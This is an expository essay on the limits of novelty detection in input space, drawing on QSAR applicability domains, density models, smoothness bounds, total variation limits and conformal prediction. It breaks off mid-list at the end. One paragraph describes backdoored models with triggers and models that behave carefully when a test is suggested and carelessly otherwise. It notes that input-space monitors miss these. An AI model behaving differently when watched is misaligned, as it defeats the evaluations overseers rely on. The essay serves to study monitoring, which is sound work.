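# Can novelty detection in input space catch AI failures caused by hidden mechanisms?

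## What does a novelty detector measure, and what is a hidden mechanism?

Novelty detection is a way of deciding when to distrust a trained model. A second, usually much simpler program compares each new input with the model's training data and raises an alarm if the input is too different. Chemists run such checks on models that predict toxicity, and engineers and machine-learning researchers run them on neural networks that classify sensor readings or photographs. The practice rests on an assumption about where models go wrong. *scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026), which describes a software library for chemists, says that a model's predictions are trustworthy "only for molecules resembling its training data". Read strictly, this makes resemblance necessary for trust, but a monitor that stays silent whenever an input looks familiar treats resemblance as sufficient, which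 is a much stronger claim.

An invented case shows how the stronger claim can fail. A model uses a molecule's structure to predict whether it is toxic. A chemist enters a new molecule whose closest relatives in the training data are all harmless. The model predicts with high confidence that the new molecule is harmless, and the novelty detector does not flag it because it lies in the middle of a crowded region of the training data. But liver enzymes turn this molecule, unlike its relatives, into a poison. Regulators already plan for this kind of error. The *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for authorities that assess chemical models, calls for additional justification when a model predicts no hazard for a substance that the body turns into hazardous products.

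The enzymes are a hidden mechanism, which is a cause of the true answer or of the model's output that the monitor does not observe and that can change while the input still looks ordinary.

### How a detector works

The builder of a novelty detector first represents each input as a list of numbers. A photograph becomes its pixel values, and a molecule becomes a set of descriptors, such as its weight or the count of each of a few hundred chemical fragments. Input space is the space of these raw inputs or fixed descriptions, before the model has processed them. The builder then chooses a score for how far a point lies from the training inputs, or how sparse its surroundings are, and sets a threshold based on the training inputs' own scores. The detector accepts a new input as familiar if it scores below the threshold and rejects it as novel otherwise.

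A novelty detector uses neither labels nor the model it protects. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017), a benchmark study of chemical classifiers, describes the task as a one-class problem, in which the training set defines what is normal and nobody has a sample of everything abnormal.

In a simple example, a training set has five molecules with two descriptors each: A at (1, 1), B at (1, 2), C at (2, 1), D at (2, 2) and an outlier, E, at (5, 2). Each molecule's score is its mean distance to the two nearest training molecules, not counting itself. A, B, C and D each score 1.00. E scores 3.08 because its nearest neighbours, D and C, are 3.00 and 3.16 away. If the builder excludes the highest-scoring fifth of the training set, E drops out and the threshold is 1.00. The detector then scores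 three new molecules.

| New molecule | Descriptors | Mean distance to two nearest | Nearest-neighbour detector | Bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.2, 1.4) | 0.54 | familiar | familiar |
| Q | (3.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | novel | familiar |
| R | (5, 5) | 3.62 | novel | novel |

The mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours is one version of the score. Klingspohn and colleagues, who set *k* to 5, also used the distance to the *k*th neighbour and the length of the average arrow from the new molecule to its neighbours. The last version detects extrapolation. P's two neighbours lie on different sides of it, so the arrows partly cancel and their average has length 0.22. R's neighbours both lie below it, and the length is 3.35.

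The bounding box in the last column is cruder. It records the lowest and highest training value of each descriptor and accepts any point that falls within every range. Here the ranges are 1 to 5 and 1 to 2, so Q passes, although it lies in the gap between the cluster and E.

Leverage, which comes from linear regression, measures how far an input lies from the average training input, relative to how widely the training inputs spread in that direction: h = 1/n + (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄), where n is the number of training inputs, x̄ is their average, and S is the matrix of summed squares and products of their deviations from x̄. Q, the molecule in the gap, has a leverage of 0.43, so by this measure it is more ordinary than E, a training molecule with a leverage of 0.93.

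A density model estimates how densely the training inputs cluster around each point, and the detector rejects inputs in sparse regions. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states in medical recordings and used it to detect epileptic seizures.

An input is familiar only relative to a particular detector and its set of descriptors. The choice of descriptors matters at least as much as the formula. The OECD's experts warn that a similarity index alone may not be enough to call two molecules similar, because a fragment that is decisive for one property can be irrelevant to another.

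Klingspohn and colleagues list three ways to set the threshold. One is the quantile rule from the example, which needs only the training scores. The other two start from a tolerable error rate, either over all accepted predictions or at a given score, and require cases with known answers. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, the detector will flag about 5% of inputs that resemble the training data, but this does not guarantee how many of the remaining 95% the model gets right.

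### Bishop's proposal and the chemists' rule

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) is a standard reference for applying the idea to neural networks. Bishop addressed a problem in industry, where companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. He identified novel input data as an important potential source of errors, proposed a procedure for measuring novelty, and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several substances at once.

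The procedure compares two explanations of an input x: either it came from the training distribution, with density p_in(x), or it came from somewhere else, with density p_out(x). If a share α of all inputs comes from somewhere else, Bayes' rule gives

P(novel | x) = α·p_out(x) / [α·p_out(x) + (1 − α)·p_in(x)].

Nobody knows p_out. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) describes Bishop's suggestion to treat it as a constant because novel inputs could appear anywhere in a wide region. The formula then depends on x only through p_in(x), so the test rejects an input where the training density is low.

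How well the rule works depends on how good that guess is. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Zhang and Wischik give a counterexample in which the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD inputs follow a much narrower bell curve with mean 0 and variance ε². The average log density that the training curve assigns to a batch of inputs with mean 0 is −½ log 2π minus half the batch's variance. The OOD inputs cluster near 0, where the training density is highest, so they score *higher* on average than the training data, by (1 − ε²)/2.

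In many dimensions, a region can have high probability density and still contain almost no samples. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 10 units away. A density-based detector therefore rates the centre as the least novel point, even though no training input has been near it. Nearest-neighbour distance also fails to flag the centre, because the centre is about 10 units from nearly every sample, while two random samples are typically about 14 units apart.

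The same thing happens with real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39, so by this measure the house numbers were more typical of the training data than new photographs from the same collection. Two other kinds of density model produced the same reversal. The comparison involved no classifier predictions, so it shows only whether a detector recognises unusual inputs, not whether it catches wrong outputs.

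Chemists met this problem when regulators needed to know when to accept a model's prediction in place of a laboratory test. The models, called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list "a defined domain of applicability" as the third of five things that should accompany a model. The applicability domain is the range of inputs and responses within which a model is claimed to predict with a stated reliability.

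A nearest-neighbour score over descriptors implements only part of that definition. The 2004 explanatory note ties the domain to the types of structure, physicochemical properties and mechanisms of action for which a model can give reliable predictions, so a molecule that acts by an unfamiliar mechanism would fall outside the domain even if its structure were ordinary. The 2023 framework adds metabolism to what a domain should take into account, but prescribes no method for drawing the boundary. It also has assessors check the reliability of each prediction as a separate step. Suppose a model classifies a substance as safe for skin, but the substance is known to bind to proteins, which is one way that skin allergies start. The assessor then needs an additional explanation before relying on the prediction. The OECD's experts write that a thorough check of the single prediction may offer more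 insight than the applicability domain does.

### Novelty is not the same as doubt

Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, treats novelty as only one sign that a prediction may be wrong. He expects most misclassifications to occur where the classes overlap, and inputs there may be thoroughly familiar. His remedy is the reject option, in which the network estimates the probability of each class and classifies the input only if the largest probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. The paper also lists the distribution of the input data as one influence on a prediction's uncertainty, along with uncertainty in the network's parameters and noise in the answers it learned from.

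The reject option belongs to confidence estimation, which judges how reliable a prediction is from the trained model itself, for example from its class probabilities. Klingspohn and colleagues distinguish this from novelty detection, which flags molecules far from the training set but does not measure how close they are to the boundary where the classifier switches classes. They expected closeness to that boundary to predict error better than distance from the training set, and chemists have since tested that expectation at some length.

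Confidence estimates can also miss a hidden mechanism. Suppose the training molecules A and B are both harmless. A classifier that uses the two nearest neighbours then assigns P a 100% probability of being harmless. If P is the molecule that the liver turns into a poison, the confidence estimate misses the danger just as the novelty score does, because both depend on the same neighbours.

Detection in feature space, the space of a model's internal representations of its inputs, lies between the two approaches. RBC Borealis' *OOD detection II*, a tutorial on these methods, describes applying the same distance and density scores either to the raw data or to the representation at any layer of a classifier trained with labels. Distance means something different in feature space because training pulls together inputs that the model treats alike and pushes apart those it treats differently. A feature-space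 score therefore carries information about the labels even when its formula doesn't use them. But if the model's layers discard some detail of the input, a detector that works on the later layers cannot recover it.

### Counting alarms and errors

Predictions fall into four cells, depending on whether the input is familiar or novel and whether the model's output is right or wrong. The counts here are invented and cover 1,000 predictions.

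| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no alarm | 840 | 60 |
| Novel, alarm | 60 | 40 |

Error recall is the share of all wrong outputs that the detector flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, here 60 of 900, or 6.7%. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

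This detector is informative, because the model errs on 40% of the novel inputs and 6.7% of the familiar ones. A plot of error against novelty would show a clear upward trend. The detector still misses most of the errors, because familiar inputs are nine times as common as novel ones. A study can therefore correctly report that the error rate rises with distance from the training data even though most errors occur close to it.

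Recall and false alarms both change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score over all thresholds. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose two wrong outputs have novelty scores of 3.62 and 0.54, and three right outputs have scores of 1.58, 0.70 and 0.50. The wrong output scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

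A detector's AUROC depends on what counts as positive. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) surveys benchmarks in which the detector has to tell normal inputs from abnormal ones. Klingspohn and colleagues instead asked how well a score ranks predictions from most to least reliable. The same detector can have an AUROC near 1 on the first task and near 0.5 on the second, for instance if it separates two collections of photographs perfectly but the classifier makes mistakes equally often on both.

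### Where a mechanism can hide

A hidden mechanism can be part of the world, where the true answer y depends on both the measured input x and a variable z that nobody measured. Two cases with the same x but different z can then have different answers. The model's output and the detector's score depend only on x, so they are identical in the two cases, and no choice of distance or threshold will separate the cases.

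Sometimes z is hidden only because the descriptors are poor. In the liver example, the molecule's full structure may well determine whether the enzymes act on it, so better descriptors could bring the difference into x. Klingspohn and colleagues say that classes overlap partly because imperfect descriptors cannot distinguish subtle features of the classes. Other hidden variables lie outside the molecule. If one patient has the enzyme and another lacks it, no description of the molecule will distinguish the two cases.

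The usual categories of distribution shift mostly leave out hidden mechanisms. Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change in style or domain, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Both change P(X), the distribution of inputs, which gives a detector something to find. An unmeasured variable can alter P(Y | X), the relation between input and answer, without changing P(X). A detector may still catch the change if the variable happens to affect the measurements, as a failing pump might affect a sensor reading.

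A hidden mechanism can also be inside the model. The model may have learned a shortcut, a rule that worked in training because some feature, such as grass in photographs of cows, happened to accompany the right answer. Somebody may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only in response to a certain input or cue, called the trigger. Or the model may follow a conditional policy and change its behaviour on a cue, for example acting carefully when the text suggests a test and carelessly otherwise, whether or not anyone intended that.

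Unlike an unmeasured variable, a trigger or cue is usually part of the model's input, so a detector could in principle find it. But the detector weighs each pixel or word by how unusual it is, while the model may rely heavily on a detail that barely changes the distance score. An ordinary word or a date can serve as a cue without being rare. The link between the cue and the changed behaviour exists only in the model's internals, which an input-space detector does not examine. Some researchers have therefore turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons.

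## When does a familiar input guarantee a small error?

It's reasonable to trust a model near its training data if both its predictions and the true values change gradually as the input changes. If the model accurately predicts one molecule's toxicity, and a similar molecule has a similar toxicity, then the model can be badly wrong about the second molecule only if its prediction jumps between the two. A short calculation turns this argument into a guaranteed limit on the error.

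### The smoothness bound

Let g(x) be the true answer for input x, and let f(x) be the model's prediction. Suppose that over a distance d the true answer changes by at most L_g·d and the prediction by at most L_f·d. Mathematicians call functions with such a speed limit Lipschitz continuous, and the limits their Lipschitz constants. Now take a new input x and a training input t at distance d from it. The prediction changes by at most L_f·d between x and t, it differs from the truth at t by the training error there, and the truth changes by at most L_g·d between t and x. Therefore

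|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(t) − g(t)| + (L_f + L_g)·d.

If the error at t is 0.1, the two constants add up to 2, and the distance is 0.05, then the error at x is at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2.

Every training point gives a valid bound, so we can use the lowest. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023), a paper on learning to control robots from recorded data, takes the minimum over the whole data set. The nearest point does not always give the lowest bound. For example, a training point at distance 0.06 where the model makes no error gives a bound of 0.12, which is lower than the 0.2 from the closer point.

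Roboticists use the same bound to plan safe movements. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) defines a "trusted domain" of all points within a fixed radius of some training point. Its planner keeps movements inside this domain and prefers regions where the training errors are low. The domain check is a novelty detector with a proven error bound, but the proof requires the Lipschitz constant of the error to hold everywhere in the domain.

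That requirement is hard to check, because nobody knows how steep the true function is between the training points. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a known limit on the steepness. One can measure the steepest slope between pairs of training points, but the true function may be steeper elsewhere.

Even a correct bound can be too loose to be very useful. *DNNR* (2022), which presents a method for predicting numbers from nearest neighbours, compared such bounds with actual errors. The bounds held, but they were about ten times larger than the errors. Smaller bounds did go with smaller errors, so the bounds still helped to rank predictions.

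Collecting more data tightens the bound, but slowly if the inputs vary in many dimensions. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses the standard result that the expected distance to the nearest of N training points shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), where m is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Halving the distance takes 2^m times as much data, which is 4 times as much for m = 2 and about a million times for m = 20.

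The true function can also be extremely steep, as at the activity cliffs chemists find between very similar molecules. A planted backdoor can make the model steep too. If the true answer changes by 3 units over a distance of 0.05, L_g is at least 60. With L_f = 1, the bound in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.1 + 61 × 0.05 = 3.15. The bound still holds, but it is too large to justify trusting the prediction.

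### When the answer depends on something nobody measured

The bound assumes that the true answer depends only on x. Suppose instead that it is g(x) + 3z, where z is an unmeasured variable equal to 0 or 1. Throughout training, z was 0, but it becomes 1 when a factory switches to a new raw material that no sensor registers. The model's prediction was within 0.2 of the old answer, so it is at least 2.8 away from the new one. The distance to the training data is still 0.05, and the novelty detector returns the same score as before.

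The algebra of the bound is correct, but the training error of 0.1 is out of date because it was measured when z was 0. If an engineer measured the error at t again, it would be at least 2.9.

If z varied during training, however, the training set may contain two cases with the same x and answers 3 units apart. No finite L_g fits both, and any prediction for that x will be at least 1.5 units away from one of the two answers. *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) accounts for this by including a separate term for label uncertainty in its bound. Training on inputs that cover the space more evenly reduces the distances but doesn't change the label term.

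Statisticians separate the two kinds of change by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and answers:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X).

In the factory example, the new raw material changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). If a detector flags input x with probability a(x), its overall alarm rate is the sum of P(X = x)·a(x) over all inputs. That sum does not depend on P(Y | X), so the new material does not change the alarm rate. This holds for any function a, whether the detector is a bounding box or a neural network. A larger sample does not help, because P(X) also determines the probability of any batch of independent inputs.

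In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) gave an early statement of the problem and called the unmeasured variable a hidden context. "Mild weather", for example, means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa, and rules for predicting the weather may change radically with the season. They also described a system Kubat had built to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to underloaded ones. The system could measure only the lengths of processor and disk queues. Whether a given queue length meant that a computer was overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, which the system could not measure. The same kinds of work recurred from time to time.

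Widmer and Kubat addressed this problem with FLORA, a family of programs that learn only from a window of recent examples. FLORA2 shrinks its window by 20% when it detects a possible change in context. The signs are a fall in the accuracy of its recent predictions or a sudden growth in the number of rules it needs to describe the positive examples. Both signs depend on labels. In Widmer and Kubat's setting, the program receives the correct answer immediately after each prediction, but a novelty detector has to work without those answers.

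Labels are not always enough to track a changing rule. Widmer and Kubat cite earlier theoretical work that began by observing that no learner can keep up if the rule may change in any way at all. In the extreme case, the rule switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, so a learner cannot use past labels to infer the current rule.

### The most that any detector can achieve

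Many hidden causes change the inputs only partly, which limits what a detector can do. Let P₀ be the distribution of inputs on which the model works, and P₁ the distribution of inputs on which it fails. A detector flags some set A of inputs. Its detection rate is P₁(A), the share of failing inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is P₀(A).

The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| that any set A can produce. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Since the detector's own set A cannot have a larger gap than the largest one,

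detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

The inequality is old and appears in several fields. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) prove it in *DOCTOR* for a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews its use on detectors of AI-written text, which get worse as AI and human writing become more alike.

The table applies the limit to an invented stream of 100,000 inputs. The model fails on 1,000 of them. The detector has a false alarm rate of 5%, so it raises 4,950 false alarms on the other 99,000.

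| Total variation distance | Highest possible detection rate | Failures caught, at most | False alarms per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 150 | 33 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 5 |

At distance 0, failing inputs look exactly like ordinary ones. The detector flags 5% of all inputs, so it catches 5% of the failures, the same as if it flagged inputs at random. A hidden variable produces this case if it is unrelated to x and does the same damage at every x.

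At distance 0.1, the detector catches 15% of the failures only if they are distributed favorably. Suppose one type of input makes up 5% of the ordinary inputs and 15% of the failing ones, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Flagging every input of this type gives the figures in the table. But if the type makes up 20% of the ordinary inputs and 30% of the failing ones, the distance is still 0.1, and a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% can flag only a quarter of the type. It then catches 7.5% of the failures. The total variation distance (TV) also limits the AUROC to at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. At a distance of 0.1, the maximum is 0.595, not far above chance.

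At distance 1, a perfect detector exists, and it needs none of the false alarms in the table.

A monitor can do better by judging many inputs together. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that reliable detection at a distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples. That is roughly a hundred samples when δ is 0.1, and no number is enough when δ is 0. Judging inputs together can show that a whole batch comes from the failing distribution, but it does not identify a single wrong output among many right ones.

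The distance depends on what the monitor records. Adding a variable can increase the distance or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it, because a detector can ignore the new variable. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured how much this can matter in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including the arcade game Seaquest, together with checks meant to detect when the programs' assumptions no longer held. Then they changed the environment, for example by swapping the up and down controls, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

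In Seaquest, the checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 52% of the failures. The researchers then extended the checks to cover more of the relations between variables in the execution records, without changing the programs. Adding relations relevant to the change reduced the share of missed failures to about 4%, while adding unrelated ones reduced it only to 50%. The failures had therefore left traces in records that the original checks did not use.

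Cao and colleagues also tried a general monitor that learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs. It missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures, but when the environment changed and the program kept working, it raised an alarm 69% of the time. It was good at recognising that something had changed and poor at telling whether the change did any harm. A one-line rule that raised an alarm when the program's success count fell below half its usual level missed 7% of the failures and raised an alarm in 11% of the harmless cases. That rule looks at the outcome, which a pure novelty detector does not see. (The general monitor also used success counts where it could, so its low miss rate is not evidence for input novelty alone.)

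*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, data often cannot provide a useful upper limit on the total variation distance between them. A finite sample from a smooth distribution looks just like a sample from a distribution over an enormous number of isolated points, even though the total variation distance between the two is 1. A lower limit is possible because it only requires finding a set of inputs that is clearly more common in one distribution than in the other. A detector that works therefore proves that failures are detectable, but one that doesn't work proves very little about other detectors. For the same reason, the absence of an alarm from a novelty detector doesn't guarantee that the inputs still come from the training distribution.

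### Why distinguishable failures can still be hard to find

A distance of 1 guarantees that a perfect detector exists, but building it requires knowing where the failures are. Suppose a model fails on exactly the molecules that contain a certain fragment. A rule that flags the fragment is then a perfect detector. But if those molecules are in the middle of a dense region of the training data, a novelty detector accepts all of them.

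For any given false alarm rate, the detector that catches the most failures ranks inputs by the ratio of their density among failures to their density among ordinary cases. Zhang and Wischik derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Granese and colleagues show that, when the failures are wrong predictions, this amounts to ranking inputs by the probability that the classifier is wrong about them. Novelty matters only to the extent that it correlates with that probability.

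The probability of error is unknown and generally can't be learned from the training samples. A good classifier also makes few mistakes, which leaves few examples for training an error detector. Granese and colleagues use the classifier's own class probabilities instead, so their method is a form of confidence estimation.

Bishop replaces the unknown density with a constant, which requires choosing a set of coordinates, because a density that is constant in one set is generally not constant in another. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) ask what happens when someone with a perfect model of the training density describes the same objects in different coordinates.

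A chemist can record a substance's solubility directly or as a base-10 logarithm, and the two numbers carry the same information. If the training density is 0.5 per unit near a solubility of 0.1 and 0.01 per unit near a solubility of 10, the second substance looks 50 times as novel as the first. Switching to logarithms stretches the scale at low values and compresses it at high ones, which multiplies the density at solubility s by 2.303·s. The densities become 0.12 and 0.23, so the first substance now looks more novel, even though the molecules are the same and both sets of densities are correct.

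Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any ranking of inputs, there is a reversible change of coordinates in which the training densities produce that ranking. One such change makes the density equal everywhere, so no input looks more novel than any other. Even if the overall shape of the distribution is fixed in advance, for instance as a bell curve, in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can preserve that shape and still swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one.

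Their most concrete example is an image of 15,625 pixels in which nearly all pixels are close to black and a few are white. Most people would pick the white pixels as the odd ones out, but a density detector accepts them and flags one particular dark grey that is hard to notice by eye. The near-black pixels are spread over many slightly different shades, while the white ones fall within a tiny range, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has the lowest density, 0.0001.

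Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely choose coordinates to sabotage a detector, but they point out that ordinary inputs have already passed through cameras, file formats and other processing that nobody designed with anomaly detection in mind. They also discuss a rival explanation for the disappointing results of density models on images. If photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the first collection would assign zero density to the second, so the fault must lie with the estimated models. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real collections are so cleanly separated, since the slightest random noise in the pixels makes them overlap. Their proofs do not settle this disagreement because they assume overlap.

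A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But someone has to specify the second density by guessing what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a proof that no test can distinguish a known distribution from a completely unspecified alternative better than chance. A builder who has some idea of how the model fails can use it to choose the descriptors or the second density. If nobody has thought of the hidden mechanism, the detector's success depends on whether the chosen coordinates happen to make that mechanism stand out.

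### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to a model's predictions, with a guarantee that requires neither smoothness nor a good model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), begins with a version that splits the labelled data in two and trains the model on one part. It then computes the size of the model's error on each case in the other part, the calibration set, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4, every future prediction gets a margin of plus or minus 0.4.

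The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, so that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A bad model has large calibration errors and therefore gets a wide margin, but it still meets the 90% target.

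That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of the target. The 90% is also an average over all new cases, easy and hard. If 90% of the cases belong to a group with 97% coverage and 10% to a group with 27% coverage, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the margins miss the true value for nearly three quarters of the predictions in the smaller group.

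If the group is on record, the remedy is to compute a separate margin for each group from that group's calibration errors, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. This restores the 90% within every group, though a group with no calibration cases gets an infinite margin. The method doesn't work for a group that nobody has recorded, such as the patients who lack a certain enzyme.

Coverage of 90% at every input would be better still. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a person who wants a prediction to be valid for them, not just on average over a population. When inputs vary continuously, no useful method can promise this for every distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by adding a rare spike at one input x, where the answer takes some other value y. If the spike is rare enough, the training set will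 almost certainly not contain it, so the method cannot detect whether it is there. To guarantee coverage in both cases, the method must include y in its predicted range at x with a probability of at least 90%. The same reasoning applies to every other y, so the margin is infinite at least 90% of the time. The spike is a formal version of a large error on a familiar input, since x can be arbitrarily close to the training points.

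Coverage at every input would still not prevent errors caused by a hidden variable. Suppose a drug is harmless to the 95% of patients who have a certain enzyme and toxic to the rest, and the input describes only the drug. The answer "harmless" is then correct for 95% of the patients at that input, which exceeds the target, but wrong for every patient without the enzyme.

A changed mechanism breaks the guarantee because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. In the factory example, all true answers move up by 3 units while the margin stays at 0.4. Any answer that used to fall within the margin is now at least 2.6 units from the prediction, so coverage drops from 90% to at most 10%. Some weighted versions of conformal prediction correct for a change in P(X), but P(X) has not changed here, so the weights have no effect. The margin widens to roughly 3 units only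 after somebody collects labelled cases from the new conditions and repeats the calibration.

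## How well does distance from the training data predict errors in chemistry?

Chemists can test whether distance predicts error because laboratories have measured the properties of many thousands of molecules. They withhold some of these measurements when training a model, have the model predict them, and check whether the molecules it gets wrong are the ones farthest from the training data.

A typical model predicts the result of the Ames test, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to a substance to see whether it causes mutations. A chemist starts with several thousand molecules with known test results and counts how often each of 166 chemical fragments occurs in each molecule. A program called a random forest then builds many decision trees from random samples of these data. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the counts to sort the training molecules into small groups.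 The same questions place a new molecule in one group in each tree. If 8 of the 10 training molecules in that group cause mutations, the tree gives the new molecule an 80% probability of doing so. The forest averages these probabilities over all its trees and predicts the more likely result.

The forest makes a prediction for any molecule, however unusual, but laboratories have measured only a small fraction of possible molecules. As Toplak, Močnik and colleagues explain in *Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability Methods for Quantifying the Applicability Domain* (2014), European law increasingly requires toxicity data on chemicals and encourages alternatives to animal tests, including models like this one.

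You can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether to trust a single prediction. Hanser (2018), in *Applicability Domain*, gives the example of a model that is right 83% of the time. That may be good enough for screening a million molecules, where one mistake matters little. But a risk assessment concerns one substance, so the assessor needs to know how reliable the model is for that substance. Regulators ask for an applicability domain for this reason.

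### Early studies of distance and error

In 2004, Robert Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck reported that similarity to the training molecules was a good way to separate accurate QSAR predictions from inaccurate ones. In 2008, Igor Tetko and colleagues compared several measures for this purpose on models of toxicity to a single-celled freshwater organism. The best measure was how much an ensemble of models disagreed about a molecule's toxicity, rather than a distance between molecules.

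Iurii Sushko and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2010 with models of the Ames test. Klingspohn and colleagues call it a landmark study, although it covered only one data set. They cite its finding that measures that used only the descriptors did worse than those that also used the trained classifier.

Sushko and colleagues used "distance to model" to mean any score that rises as expected accuracy falls. Klingspohn and colleagues point out that most of these scores aren't distances. So when papers in this literature report that errors grow with the distance to the model, the "distance" may be disagreement between models or a class probability close to 50%, which can occur for familiar molecules.

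### Six classifiers and ten data sets

Klingspohn and colleagues separated the two kinds of measure and compared them on ten public data sets of 186 to more than 7,000 molecules. The predicted properties included the Ames result and the effect on CYP1A2, a liver enzyme. They used six types of classifier: random forests, neural networks, support vector machines, boosted decision stumps, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear discriminant analysis. Each classifier learned from four fifths of a data set and predicted the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that every molecule served as a test case.

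They computed seven novelty measures. Six were versions of the nearest-neighbour scores described earlier. The seventh, cosine distance, compares the proportions of fragments in two molecules, regardless of the totals. A molecule with fragment counts (1, 2) has a cosine distance of 0 from one with (2, 4) and 0.2 from one with (2, 1). The score averages this distance over the five nearest training molecules. Most of the confidence measures were class probabilities, and some were based on disagreement within an ensemble.

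For every classifier, each confidence measure had a better mean rank across the ten data sets than any novelty measure. The table compares each classifier's top-ranked confidence measure with cosine distance, the best novelty measure for five of the six classifiers. The last two columns show the number of data sets on which each measure ranked predictions significantly better than chance.

| Classifier | CYP1A2 AUROC, confidence | CYP1A2 AUROC, cosine | Ames AUROC, confidence | Ames AUROC, cosine | Data sets above chance, confidence | Data sets above chance, cosine |
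|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 10 | 5 |
| Neural networks | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 10 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 9 | 6 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 10 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 10 | 7 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 9 | 6 |

Nearly all of the 0.81 AUROC for cosine distance comes from the accuracy of the random forest. Klingspohn and colleagues ranked molecules by class membership and did not use wrong predictions as the positive cases. For the Ames test, the list begins with the molecules that the forest classifies as mutagens, from the most to the least reliable prediction, followed by those it classifies as non-mutagens, from the least to the most reliable. The AUROC is the probability that a random true mutagen ranks higher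 on this list than a random true non-mutagen.

The forest correctly identified 82.3% of the mutagens and 77.0% of the non-mutagens. Pairs of one true mutagen and one true non-mutagen therefore divide as follows:

- In 63% of pairs, the forest classifies both molecules correctly, so the mutagen stands higher whatever the reliability measure.
- In 4% of pairs, it gets both wrong, so the mutagen always stands lower.
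- In 33% of pairs, it gets exactly one wrong and puts both molecules in the same class. Only here does the reliability measure determine the order.

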